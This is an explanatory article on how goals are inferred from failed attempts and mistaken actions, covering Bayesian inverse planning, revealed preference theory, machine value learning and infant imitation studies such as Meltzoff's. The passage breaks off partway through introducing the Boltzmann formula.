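# Inferring intended goals from failed attempts and mistaken actions

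## Goals, beliefs, planning and the ways an action goes wrong

Goal inference is working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this routinely, even when the action fails. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, toddlers who saw an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart went on to pull it apart themselves. Developmental psychologists study how children acquire this ability, cognitive scientists build mathematical models of it, and computer scientists want machines to have it so that a machine can learn what people want by watching them. All three fields face the same difficulty, which is that people's actions depend not only on what they want but also on what they believe, how far ahead they think and how well they carry out the movement. The result also depends on chance.

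A man walks up to a door and pushes it, but the door opens only when pulled, so it stays shut. An observer has to infer whether he wanted it to stay shut.

### Five explanations for a closed door

Someone who pushes a door that only opens by pulling may simply believe that it opens by pushing. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the designer Don Norman (2013) admits to making this mistake, and people now call confusing doors "Norman doors". According to *Norman Doors*, from the design podcast 99% Invisible, some of them have a shape that suggests pushing when only pulling works.

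Or he may know how the door works but push it without thinking because he is reading a message, when a second's thought would have stopped him. Or he may have decided to pull but knocked the door while reaching for the handle. It would be bad luck if he instead pulled, as he should, and the latch jammed. Finally, he may be closing up for the night and leaning on the door to check that it is shut, in which case nothing has gone wrong.

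| Source of the outcome | What he wants | What he believes | What he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | To get through | It opens by pushing | Push | Pushes |
| Limited planning | To get through | It opens by pulling, if he thought about it | Nothing; habit takes over | Pushes |
| Faulty execution | To get through | It opens by pulling | Pull | Pushes |
| Bad luck | To get through | It opens by pulling | Pull | Pulls; the latch jams |
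| No failure | To check that it is shut | It opens by pulling | Push | Pushes |

A *failed attempt* is an action that does not reach its goal. A *mistaken action* is one that serves the person's own goal worse than another available action would have. The first three rows describe actions that are both. The jammed latch is a failed attempt but not a mistaken action, because nothing else the man could have done would have worked better. A mistaken action can also succeed, as when he pushes the door and someone on the way out opens it a moment later.

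Research on human error draws some of the same lines. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by intention. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse; if they did go as planned and still missed the goal, the plan was inadequate and the error is a "mistake". A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose has made a mistake. Either patient may get the wrong dose, so the outcome alone does not show which error occurred. (Reason's "mistake" is narrower than "mistaken action" as defined above, which takes in slips too.)

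The boundaries between these categories are less clear than in the table. A contributor to Human Kinetics' *Push or pull* had used the same glass doors, with identical handles on both sides, every day for a year and still guessed each time. Someone who is guessing has no false belief. If pushing and pulling seem equally likely to work, pushing is reasonable, and one could attribute its failure to ignorance or luck. The push is also partly a test, since the person learns from it which way the door opens.

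Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* that actions alone don't show how common each kind of error is, because someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a wrong belief. They therefore had people think aloud while playing puzzle games that come without instructions, and matched the speech to the actions. Across 144 completed games by 64 players, they recorded 15 firmly held false conclusions about how a game worked, of which players later corrected 11; 1,002 attempts that did not reach the goal or subgoal the player was pursuing, of which players recovered from 916; and 136 inputs that differed from what the player meant to do, of which players corrected 134.

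The low count of false beliefs may be an underestimate. Players do not say everything they think, and many failed plans may rest on misunderstandings that nobody voiced. On another 79 occasions, players said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation. The sample also excludes unfinished games, so it misses any player whom a false belief kept from finishing.

### The vocabulary

A *goal* is the state of affairs a person is trying to bring about, in this case being on the other side of the door. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, distinguish it from an intention, which they define as a goal together with the plan chosen to reach it. Cutting up a box may be "opening it" or "making kindling", depending on the goal. They add that a goal can be an action in itself, as when a child wants to open a box with her own new scissors. Their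 test is whether she is pleased if someone else opens the box first. The same test works for the door. If someone holds it open, a man who wants to get through will walk in, but a man who is locking up will not be pleased.

A *reward function* represents what a person wants by giving numerical scores to states and actions. A goal is the simplest case, where being through the door scores one and everything else scores zero. Richer functions can express trade-offs. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of someone in a garden, for whom smelling a rose scores above zero, though not the hundredth time in a row, and pricking a finger on the thorns scores below zero.

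The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows each action in each state. When this door is shut, pulling it nearly always opens it, and pushing it leaves it shut. The man's *internal model* is his own version of those rules, and it may be wrong. He also has beliefs about the present state, which can be wrong even if he understands the rules correctly. Norman tells of a friend caught between two rows of glass doors in a post office. The friend knew how swinging doors work, but had drifted sideways without noticing and was pushing on the hinge side. When nothing moved, he concluded that the door was locked. Modellers usually represent a belief as a probability distribution. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses probabilities for the places where each object might be. A distribution can represent the beliefs of someone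 who is guessing or someone who is certain but wrong.

A *policy* specifies what a person does in each state. The *planner* is the process, sound or faulty, that turns a reward function and beliefs into a policy. Two people with the same goal and beliefs can still act differently if one plans more carefully than the other.

### The general form of the inference

An observer sees only the actions and their results, and has to work back to the rest. In its general form the calculation is a single line of probability theory:

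P(g, b, p | a) ∝ P(g, b, p) × P(a | g, b, p)

Here g is the goal (or reward function), b the person's beliefs, p the planner and a the observed actions. The term P(g, b, p) is the *prior*, the probability of a given combination of goal, beliefs and planner before observing the actions. The term P(a | g, b, p) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that goal, those beliefs and that planner would take those actions. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every combination, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each combination after observing the actions.

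The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the door example. It leaves out bad luck because that explanation assumes the man pulled the door, and he pushed it.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a push | After the push | If he then pulls | If he walks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get through, believes it opens by pushing | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Wants to get through, is not thinking | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
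| Wants to get through, knows the door, pushes only by a slip | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Wants to check that it is shut | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The last two columns are based on assumed chances of what he does after the failed push. From top to bottom, the chances that he pulls are 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.05, and the chances that he walks away are 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.95. If he pulls, the observer can be about 99 per cent sure that he wanted to get through, but is almost as unsure as before whether he held a false belief or was not thinking. Observers can often infer the goal more easily than the reason for the error.

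Goal, beliefs and planner need not be independent in the prior. For example, a man with a bunch of keys at closing time is more likely both to want the door shut and to know which way it opens. The surroundings also affect the prior. A flat plate normally marks the side of a door to push, so a plate on the pull side makes a false belief about which way the door opens more probable.

The likelihood takes more work, because behaviour unfolds in steps. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives each step three factors:

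P(action | belief, goal) × P(next state | state, action) × P(new belief | next state)

The man acts on the door as he believes it to be. The real door then determines what happens, and what he sees changes his belief before he acts again. Only the first factor, his choice of action, depends on the goal. The second factor is the dynamics. If the observer knows how the door works, this factor is the same whatever the man wanted, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. The door staying shut is therefore not in itself evidence that he wanted it shut. The observer can infer his goal from his choice to push and from what he does once he sees the result. Tomasello and colleagues note that failure usually brings disappointment and renewed effort, often with a different approach, and an observer can use both as evidence.

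The planner in that model is fixed in advance and Boltzmann-rational, so it takes worse actions less often but can still take them. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the plan separately, between the goal and the action, so that a person can faithfully carry out a poor plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds a small probability that the person does something other than what they planned, and another that the goal itself is temporarily wrong, as when someone spelling a word with blocks has a misspelling in mind. How long an error lasts helps to show whether it lies in the goal, the plan or the action. In the paper's example, someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys may just have made a false step, whereas someone who gets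 as far as the bus stop before turning back more likely failed to plan.

Every simplification of the general formula removes possible explanations. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) assumes that the person knows the true state of the environment, which greatly reduces the computation needed. If we make the same assumption about the man at the door, the first row of the table drops out, and the probability that he was checking the door rises from 11 to 22 per cent. If we also assume that he always thinks before he acts, the probability rises to 83 per cent for the same action.

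Cognitive scientists call this way of reasoning *inverse planning* because it runs a model of planning backwards from the actions. The corresponding term in machine learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The two overlap, but according to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the behaviour is approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of a planner that may have limits.

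### Reading preferences straight off behaviour

A simpler approach would ignore beliefs and planning and treat what people do, or what they end up with, as what they prefer. Economics has a tradition of doing this, known as revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes its core as the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour, and traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to remove unobservable quantities from economics.

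The crudest form of the method uses only results, and implies that the man prefers closed doors. A careful economist would infer from his choice that he prefers pushing to pulling, but this wrongly predicts that he will keep pushing after someone puts up a sign saying "pull". In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi will probably be wrong about Sam's next meal. To infer a preference from a choice, one has to know what the chooser believed the options were. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) concludes that economists should give up the notion of revealed preference altogether.

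Its defenders reply that choices are the main data economists have, and that inferring what lies behind them adds a step where the analyst can go wrong. Beck agrees that this adds a step but sees little value in a safer inference if the predictions based on it fail.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, take the middle position that behaviour reveals preferences even where it does not carry them out. They imagine a person who, after seeing a coin land heads six times in a row, would rather get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, the person prefers the opposite arrangement. These choices are baffling on their own, but they make sense if the person thinks the other side of the coin is "due" and has a taste in fruit that does not depend on how coins fall. Both choices then put the blueberries on the side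 that seems likelier to come up, so the person evidently likes blueberries better. This conclusion depends on the assumption about fruit and coins, which the choices themselves do not supply. The ordinary reading of the man at the door also depends on an assumption, that he does not enjoy pushing doors for its own sake.

### Machines that learn from what people do

Russell proposes three principles for machines meant to serve people. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values; it starts out uncertain what those values are; and it can learn about them by observing people's choices. Russell later put the third principle more strongly, calling human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences. A household robot built this way would learn something about how much its owner wants coffee by watching the owner make it.

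The same robot would also see its owner push the wrong side of a door. If it cannot represent a mistake, it may learn to keep doors closed. Russell points out that people are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in how much they can compute, so "their actions do not always reflect their values", and that the loser of a chess game did not usually mean to lose. He thinks machines probably need much better models of human thinking to learn from such behaviour.

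Current work does not always account for mistakes. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) studies robots that choose their moves so that a person's next action will reveal their goal. One of its stated limitations is the assumption that people always act rationally and make no mistakes. That assumption rules out the first three rows of the door table, leaving only the reading that the man pushed the door to check it.

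## How infants read an adult's failed attempts

Children respond to some failed actions as attempts before they can say what anyone meant to do. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Andrew Meltzoff (1995) studied 18-month-olds, who were too young to question, so he made use of their habit of copying adults. When an adult tries to do something and fails, the child's imitation shows whether the child is copying the adult's movements or what the adult was trying to do.

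### Five toys and four groups

Meltzoff used five toys made in the laboratory, so that no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. The others were a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it, a loop and a prong to hang it on, a string of beads and a cylinder to drop it into, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a wooden dowel.

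Forty children were split into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete what Meltzoff calls the target act, such as pulling the dumbbell apart. A second group watched him fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, he brought the stick down beside the button, and he missed with the loop, the beads and the square. He failed three times with each toy, differently each time, and showed no sign in his face or words that something had gone wrong. A third group watched him handle the toys for just as long without attempting the target act. For instance, he pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards and slid the loop along past the prong. The fourth group saw no demonstration.

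Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy and scored a point for every target act, up to five. The scorer watched a videotape showing only the children's turns and did not know which group a child belonged to. The table gives the number of children, out of ten, who produced each act.

| Toy | No demonstration | Handling only | Failed attempt | Completed act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
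| Box and stick | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Loop and prong | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Beads and cylinder | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Square and dowel | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total out of 50 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 38 |

Children who had seen only failed attempts did as well as children who had seen the completed act. They were also quick, taking about five seconds on average, compared with four for children who had seen the completed act. In each of these groups, 8 of the 10 children succeeded with the first toy they were given, compared with 5 of the 20 in the other two groups.

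Each comparison rules out a different explanation. Some children will pull a dumbbell apart whatever they have seen, and the group without a demonstration gives an estimate of how many. Children might also play more with a toy after seeing an adult pick it up, and so discover the act by chance more often, but those who saw him merely handle the toys did no better than those who saw nothing. The group that saw the completed act shows the highest success rate to expect. Without that group, five out of ten children succeeding with the square would look like a failure to understand the adult, but 18-month-olds have trouble fitting a hole over a peg.

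These children could also copy pointless movements. Nine of the ten in the handling group reproduced at least one of the adult's arbitrary acts, compared with two of the other 30 children. Children who had watched the loop fall beside the prong could therefore have dropped it there too, but they hung it up instead.

### The same movements from a machine

Meltzoff's second experiment tested whether the movements alone suggest how they should end, even when nobody is trying to do anything. He recruited another 60 children of the same age and used only the dumbbell. Half of them watched a woman's hand slip off the end. The other half watched a box with two mechanical arms, whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards, slid off and then sprang together as her fingers did. Both groups watched for over 98 per cent of the time, and no child fussed. Eighteen of the 30 children who saw the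 woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 3 of the 30 who saw the machine, which is no more than one would expect from children who had seen no demonstration.

Meltzoff had two further arguments against a purely physical explanation. First, the adult's stick missed to the left, then to the right, then too high, so an infant who was only extrapolating the movement would naturally have produced a fourth miss. Second, the infants seemed to succeed on purpose, rather than by accident while trying to copy a slip. When their own hands slid off the tight dumbbell, they pulled harder, and they stopped once it came apart.

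He concluded that 18-month-olds interpret people's behaviour, but not the behaviour of things, in terms of goals. The comparison with the machine supports the claim about things less strongly than the claim about people, because it involved only one toy and one device, and the device lacked a face and a body as well as a goal. Studies with robots also make the boundary between people and things look less firm. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, a 2024 review, reports that infants can identify the goals of some humanoid robots from six and a half months. It also includes a study in which 17-month-olds followed a person's gaze more often than a robot's. Children may be distinguishing things that behave like agents, most clearly people, from things that do not.

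### Whether the toys give the answer away

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) made the most thorough challenge to Meltzoff's interpretation in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. They noticed that the handling group had seen neither someone trying nor the relevant parts of the objects coming together. In the failed attempts, the beads touched the rim of the cylinder before they fell, whereas in the handling demonstration they landed well to the side. A child who sees beads touch the rim may realise that they fit inside without considering what the adult was trying to do.

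The researchers had two kinds of learning in mind. In *stimulus enhancement*, another person's action draws the observer's attention to a part of an object. In *emulation*, the observer learns what can happen to the objects and makes it happen independently. An object's *affordances* are the uses it allows, such as putting things into a cylinder.

To test these possibilities, Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with copies of Meltzoff's toys and two new demonstrations. In the first, the child saw the toy in its starting state, then a screen, then the finished result, but never saw the adult's hands at work. With the box, the child only heard the buzzer. In the second, the adult held the parts still for ten seconds, usually about a centimetre apart, and then put them down. Forty 19-month-olds took part in the first experiment and forty 17-month-olds in the second, again in groups of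 ten. The researchers also recorded what each child did first. The figures are percentages of trials with a target act.

| What the child saw | Experiment 1, within 20 seconds | Experiment 1, first action | Experiment 2, within 20 seconds | Experiment 2, first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76 | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| Failed attempt | 54 | 32 | 44 | 24 |
| Start and finish only | 48 | 26 | 39 | 16 |
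| Parts held close together | – | – | 48 | 28 |
| Handling only | 25 | 12 | – | – |

Failed attempts had no reliable advantage over either of the new demonstrations. The children's first actions are also hard to reconcile with Meltzoff's interpretation. If they had understood what the adult was trying to do, they would probably have done it straight away, but most did something else first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the children were exploring the toys and found the target act along the way. They argue that this task cannot establish that toddlers read intentions, because a simpler explanation could account for the results, though they do not deny that toddlers read intentions in daily life.

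That explanation also has gaps. Ten children per group is very few for showing that two demonstrations work equally well. Averaged over both experiments, children who saw failed attempts produced about 5 percentage points more target acts than children who saw only the start and finish. The margin of error, roughly calculated from the published spreads, is about 17 points either way. Similar scores can also come from different kinds of learning. Children who watched the failed attempts had to work out that the loop should end up on the prong, which the start-and-finish group had already seen.

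The results from the group that saw the parts held together are harder to dismiss, since those children saw neither the ending nor an obvious attempt. Still, an adult who lifts a loop to the tip of a prong and holds it there looks about to hang it up. Huang and colleagues showed each arrangement only once because they worried that repeating it would look like trying and failing. They also accept that children could have learned from watching the parts move into position.

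Their results also differ from Meltzoff's. Toddlers produced the target act more often after seeing it completed than after seeing a failed attempt, by 22 points in one experiment and 26 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the combined difference was about three times its standard error. It seems safer to say that failed attempts help toddlers find the target act than that they help as much as seeing it done. The researchers suggest that their stricter scoring, which put near misses into separate categories, may have lowered the numbers.

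An earlier replication gives Meltzoff more support. In *Re-enacting intended acts*, Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) tested 12- and 18-month-olds. Huang and colleagues report that the older children produced the target act on 72 per cent of trials after seeing failed attempts and 84 per cent after seeing completed ones, and did worse when they saw only the end result. Simple emulation would predict better performance from children who had seen the end result. Huang and colleagues reply that these children never saw the starting state, so they had no change to learn from.

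Meltzoff had suggested testing children with autism, because many have difficulty understanding other minds and might therefore struggle with failed attempts. In a study from 2000 that Huang and colleagues discuss, children with autism produced the target acts. This could mean that they understand intentions better than researchers had assumed, or that children can pass the test without understanding intentions.

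### The same action with a different purpose

A better test would keep the toys and movements the same and change only what the adult appears to intend. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) came close to this in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*. Twenty infants watched an adult perform pairs of actions on objects, after which something interesting happened. The adult said "There!" after some actions, as if they were intentional, and "Woops!" after others, as if they were accidental. When the infants tried to produce the result themselves, they copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones.

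Affordances do not easily explain that difference. An infant could have learned that "woops" follows actions not worth repeating, which takes less understanding than recognizing that the adult had slipped. But the infant would still be sorting actions by how they turned out for the adult, not just by what the objects can do.

Infants also copy the same movement more or less faithfully depending on what it seems to be for. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005), an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. If the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually put it straight in the house without the hopping. If there was no house, they copied the hops and the noises, since the hopping itself then seemed to be the goal. A defender of the simpler account could answer that a toy house is an obvious place to put a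 mouse, so this experiment does not separate the two explanations as well as the one with "There!" and "Woops!".

Infants' copying can also depend on the adult's circumstances. Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds a woman who bent down and switched on a light box with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others while she held a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69 per cent of the first group used their heads to switch on the light, but only 21 per cent of the second group did. The usual interpretation is that infants assume a woman with free hands must have some reason for using her head. If her hands are full, she has no better option, so an infant with free hands need not copy her. Researchers call this *rational imitation*. It requires comparing what a person did with what else that person could have done, and the definition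 of a mistaken action requires the same comparison.

Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, tested the idea with younger infants, using a toy dog and a house. The adult walked the dog up to the front door, paused, and then made it leap into the house through the chimney. In one condition the door was locked, so the dog seemed to try the door and fail. In the other the door was wide open. When the infants took their turn, the door was always open. Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the dog use the chimney despite an open door used the chimney at least once themselves, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the locked door.

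This design has an advantage over the light box because the adult moved the dog in the same way in both conditions, whereas the blanket in the light-box study changed the adult's appearance and posture. But the effect came almost entirely from the second of two trials. On the first, the conditions did not differ reliably. Infants who used both routes in a single trial always used the door first, so they may have tried the obvious way in before going back to the odd one they had seen.

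Schwier and colleagues think that 12-month-olds understand something about why a person chooses one plan over another. They note that Gergely and colleagues interpret such results slightly differently, holding that an infant can judge whether an action is an efficient way to reach a result in the circumstances without attributing any thoughts to the person acting. Under either interpretation, infants would copy the adult's use of the chimney when the door was open.

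### How early it begins

In Bellagamba and Tomasello's study, 12-month-olds seldom completed the adult's failed attempts. Schwier and colleagues argue that this need not mean the infants missed the goal. To succeed at Meltzoff's task, a child has to imagine a result nobody has shown and then produce it with unfamiliar objects. Children could do this by 15 months in a study by Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn, which Schwier and colleagues count as a replication. For younger infants, researchers have looked for tests that require less manual skill and imagination.

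In one kind of test, an adult holds out a toy but the infant does not get it. In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), the adult sometimes teased the infant with the toy or kept it to play with herself. At other times she tried to hand it over but dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, such as by reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling than when she was unable. Six-month-olds reacted much the same to both, although a later study by Marsh and colleagues (2010) found a difference at that age.

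Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward (2008), in *Do as I do*, reduced the infant's task to picking one of two toys. An experimenter stretched towards a toy that was too far away, opening and closing her hand. The 7-month-olds then got both toys within reach, and chose the toy she had reached for on 66 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When she pointed at a toy instead, a gesture that infants of this age do not yet treat as directed at an object, they chose that toy on 42 per cent of trials, which did not differ reliably from chance.

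The comparison with pointing matters because infants can follow a movement without understanding its purpose. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a 2016 review, describes 6- and 9-month-olds who saw a reach stop halfway and then looked longer at a picture of the hand holding the object it had not been heading for. They may have just extended the line of the arm. But a pointing arm also has a direction, and it did not guide infants' choices. The failed reach held their attention on the toy longer than the point did, perhaps because the hand was moving. Yet when the reaching hand did not move, infants still picked the experimenter's toy on an average of 3.6 of the six trials and the other toy on 1.8.

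Other researchers measure how long infants look. They show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then show two variations. If the infant looks longer at one, they infer that it was more surprising. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Brandone and Wellman, 2009) used this method and showed infants a man reaching over a barrier for a ball. Some infants saw him get it and others saw him fall short. With the barrier gone, he then took the ball either by reaching straight for it or by repeating the same arc. After successful reaches, infants of 8, 10 and 12 months all looked longer at the needless arc, as though they had expected him to go straight for what he wanted. After failed reaches, only the 10- and 12-month-olds did.

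Such tests record a reaction after the event, so Brandone, Horwitz and colleagues (2014), in *Infants' goal anticipation during failed and successful reaching actions*, tracked infants' eyes while the man was still reaching. They showed 56 infants and 25 undergraduates the same reach ten times and checked whether they looked at the ball before his hand arrived. Once they had seen him succeed, both 8- and 10-month-olds began to look ahead to the ball. When he kept missing by about two centimetres on the screen, the 10-month-olds still looked ahead on the next few trials, while the 8-month-olds mostly did not. Looking time and predictive gaze do not always agree, according to the subtitle of the 2012 paper *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, but in this case both measures show a change between 8 and 10 months.

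Over three successive sets of trials, the 10-month-olds and the undergraduates looked ahead to the ball less often, from 69 per cent of trials to 50 and then 33. Brandone and colleagues suggest that they were revising their ideas about the action and its goal. They may equally have still thought that the man wanted the ball but become less confident that he would get it. A glance ahead can reflect either what the observer thinks a person wants or what the observer expects to happen, and these differ when the person keeps failing.

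It is unclear why 8-month-olds failed this test when 7-month-olds passed Hamlin's. The tasks differ in several ways, including whether the hand struggles, whether the experimenter is live and whether the infant can act. Brandone and colleagues favour the idea that younger infants need to see an outcome before they can identify a goal, though Hamlin's infants never saw one. Another proposal is that infants understand a reach by matching it to movements they can make themselves, so slightly older infants do better because they are better at reaching around things.

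That second proposal is incomplete if infants understand reaching before they can reach. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, argues that infants can understand reaches without having reached for things themselves. Earlier work found that 3-month-olds treated a reach as aimed at an object after some practice at reaching, so practice could help even if it isn't necessary.

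Infants also seem to know which emotions fit success and failure. *A construct divided*, a review of helping in early childhood, describes evidence that 8-month-olds expect people to show positive emotions when they complete a goal. In related experiments by Skerry and Spelke (2014), infants looked longer at an unhappy reaction when it followed a completed goal than when it followed a failed one. Infants who registered only the movement would have no reason to find either reaction odd.

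More recent work tends to assume this ability and build on it. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), 9-month-olds watched one hand collect blocks until a second hand stopped it from reaching a fourth. For the comparison condition, the researchers edited the fourth block out of the film, so the hands moved identically but the first hand had no block left to reach for. They used the scene to test whether infants assume that one person will not work against their own goals, and concluded that infants expect individuals to act coherently. The edited film matches the failed attempt more closely than Meltzoff's machine did, because only the object of the reach differs.

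### Working out why an attempt failed

If a toy stays silent when someone presses its button, the toy may be broken or the person may be pressing it wrongly. In 2011 Hyowon Gweon and Laura Schulz tested whether 16-month-olds can tell which explanation is more likely. The infants watched two adults try to make a toy play music. In one condition, each adult succeeded once and failed once, which suggests that the toy is unreliable. In the second condition, one adult succeeded both times and the other failed both times, which suggests that the adult who failed caused the problem.

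Each infant then tried a toy that did nothing. Infants who had seen evidence that the toy was unreliable more often reached for a different one, and those who had seen evidence that some people could not work it more often turned to a parent for help. All the infants had failed in the same way, so the difference must have come from the pattern they had seen earlier. They used a handful of outcomes to choose between causes, a kind of reasoning that Bayesian models describe formally.

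Slightly younger infants take account of possible failures, even when none occurs. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 13-month-olds an animated character that jumped over trenches to reach one of two others. It would cross a medium trench but not a deep one for the first, and a shallow trench but not a medium one for the second. The jumps were identical and always succeeded, and only the depth of the possible fall differed. When the trenches were gone, infants looked longer if the character chose the one it had risked less to reach (24.6 seconds against 21.5), so they had apparently expected it to choose the other.

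The difference is modest, but the researchers found related effects across three experiments with 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months, including in a preregistered replication. Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently. To make the inference, an infant has to consider what would have happened if the jump had gone wrong and how much the character must have wanted to get across to take that risk.

### Helping someone who fails

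Helping an adult comes closer than copying a failed attempt to showing that a child cares whether the adult succeeds. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello put 24 toddlers aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had trouble with something. For example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, or bumped into cabinet doors with his hands full. Twenty-two of the toddlers helped in at least one situation.

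Each task had a matching control. In one, the adult threw the marker down on purpose, so he had no problem for the child to solve. A child who liked picking things up could still get the marker, but toddlers fetched it far less often than when he dropped it by accident. Stimulus enhancement and affordances do not easily explain this difference, since the marker ends up in the same place either way.

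Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees helped when someone was reaching for an object, but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. A reach makes the goal unusually plain because the hand points to what the person wants, and the helper only has to hand it over. The other tasks required the helper to understand an obstacle or a botched method. The chimpanzees could have failed because they did not recognise the goal, did not see what would help, or were not motivated to help. Three animals are also too few to support general conclusions about the species.

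Meltzoff recounts an older study from 1978 in which Premack and Woodruff credited a chimpanzee with a wider understanding. They reported that the language-trained chimpanzee could look at an actor facing a problem and pick, from two pictures, the one that showed the solution. Choosing a picture does not require the animal to do anything for the actor, which may partly explain the different results. The chimpanzee could also have chosen the ending it would like itself, or the one it associated with the objects in the scene.

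*A construct divided* reviews work in which two-year-olds showed signs of physiological arousal when they saw someone fail to complete a goal. The arousal subsided once the person got help, whether from the child or from someone else. This suggests that the children wanted the person to succeed and were not just hoping to be the one who helped. For their arousal to subside at that point, they must have had some idea of what the person had been trying to do.

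### Goals of actions and states of mind

These experiments make it hard to believe that one-year-olds see only movements and objects, but it is less clear what else they see. Meltzoff distinguishes between the goal of an act and an intention in someone's mind. An infant who sees the loop fall might understand that the adult's action is for hanging it up, much as one might say that a key is for opening a door, without supposing that the adult has anything in mind. Meltzoff says his experiments cannot establish whether infants also attribute an intention to the adult. He doubts that 18-month-olds think about plans a person forms before acting, but allows that they may grasp the intention in an action as it happens.

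Woodward (2009) asks whether infants read actions or minds. Hamlin's 7-month-olds, for instance, needed to link a reaching hand with a toy, but did not need to know that wanting goes on inside a person. Brandone and colleagues think that by 10 months infants have begun to see behaviour as driven by inner states, because they can identify a goal that nobody achieves. But an unachieved goal could be the end that makes the best sense of the movement, as in the efficiency-based account, rather than something in the person's mind.

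Researchers also disagree about how the ability develops. Some think that infants first understand intentions and can therefore imitate selectively. Meltzoff and Williamson treat imitation as more basic. In their view, infants discover how other people are like themselves by copying them, and this helps infants understand other minds. Nearly all of these experiments test infants at a single age, so they cannot show which comes first.

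The failures were also of a limited kind. Meltzoff's adult knew what he wanted and how to get it, but failed to carry out the movement. The man reaching for the ball fell short, and the woman handing over a toy dropped it. In terms of the door example, these are cases of faulty execution or an obstacle, and an infant can make sense of them by assuming that the adult sees the world as it is. Someone who pushes a door in the false belief that it opens that way is harder to understand, because an observer has to keep track of both the real door and the person's belief about it. Meltzoff, following the consensus of the time, placed that ability at about three to five years of age.

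## Working back from actions to goals when errors are random

In the simplest Bayesian models of goal inference, a person knows their surroundings and what each action does, so errors never come from false beliefs. The person usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one by chance, and each error is independent of earlier ones. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and it shows which errors would mislead an observer about the goal under these assumptions and which would not.

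### The calculation

A woman is standing in a corridor with a café at the left end (goal A) and a library at the right end (goal B). An observer watches her take a few steps and tries to work out where she is going.

The observer starts by listing the goals the actor might have and giving each a prior probability. This example has two goals, each with a prior of 50 per cent. The calculation cannot return a goal that isn't on the list.

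Next, the observer works out how good each action would be for each goal. Modellers usually call this value Q and base it on the cost of the best route to the goal after taking that action. A step towards the café leaves the woman two steps nearer to it than a step away would, so the two values differ by two. For the café, a step left is therefore worth +1 and a step right –1. For the library it is the other way round. (Only the difference matters. Adding the same number to both values would not change anything that follows.)

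The Boltzmann formula then turns values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

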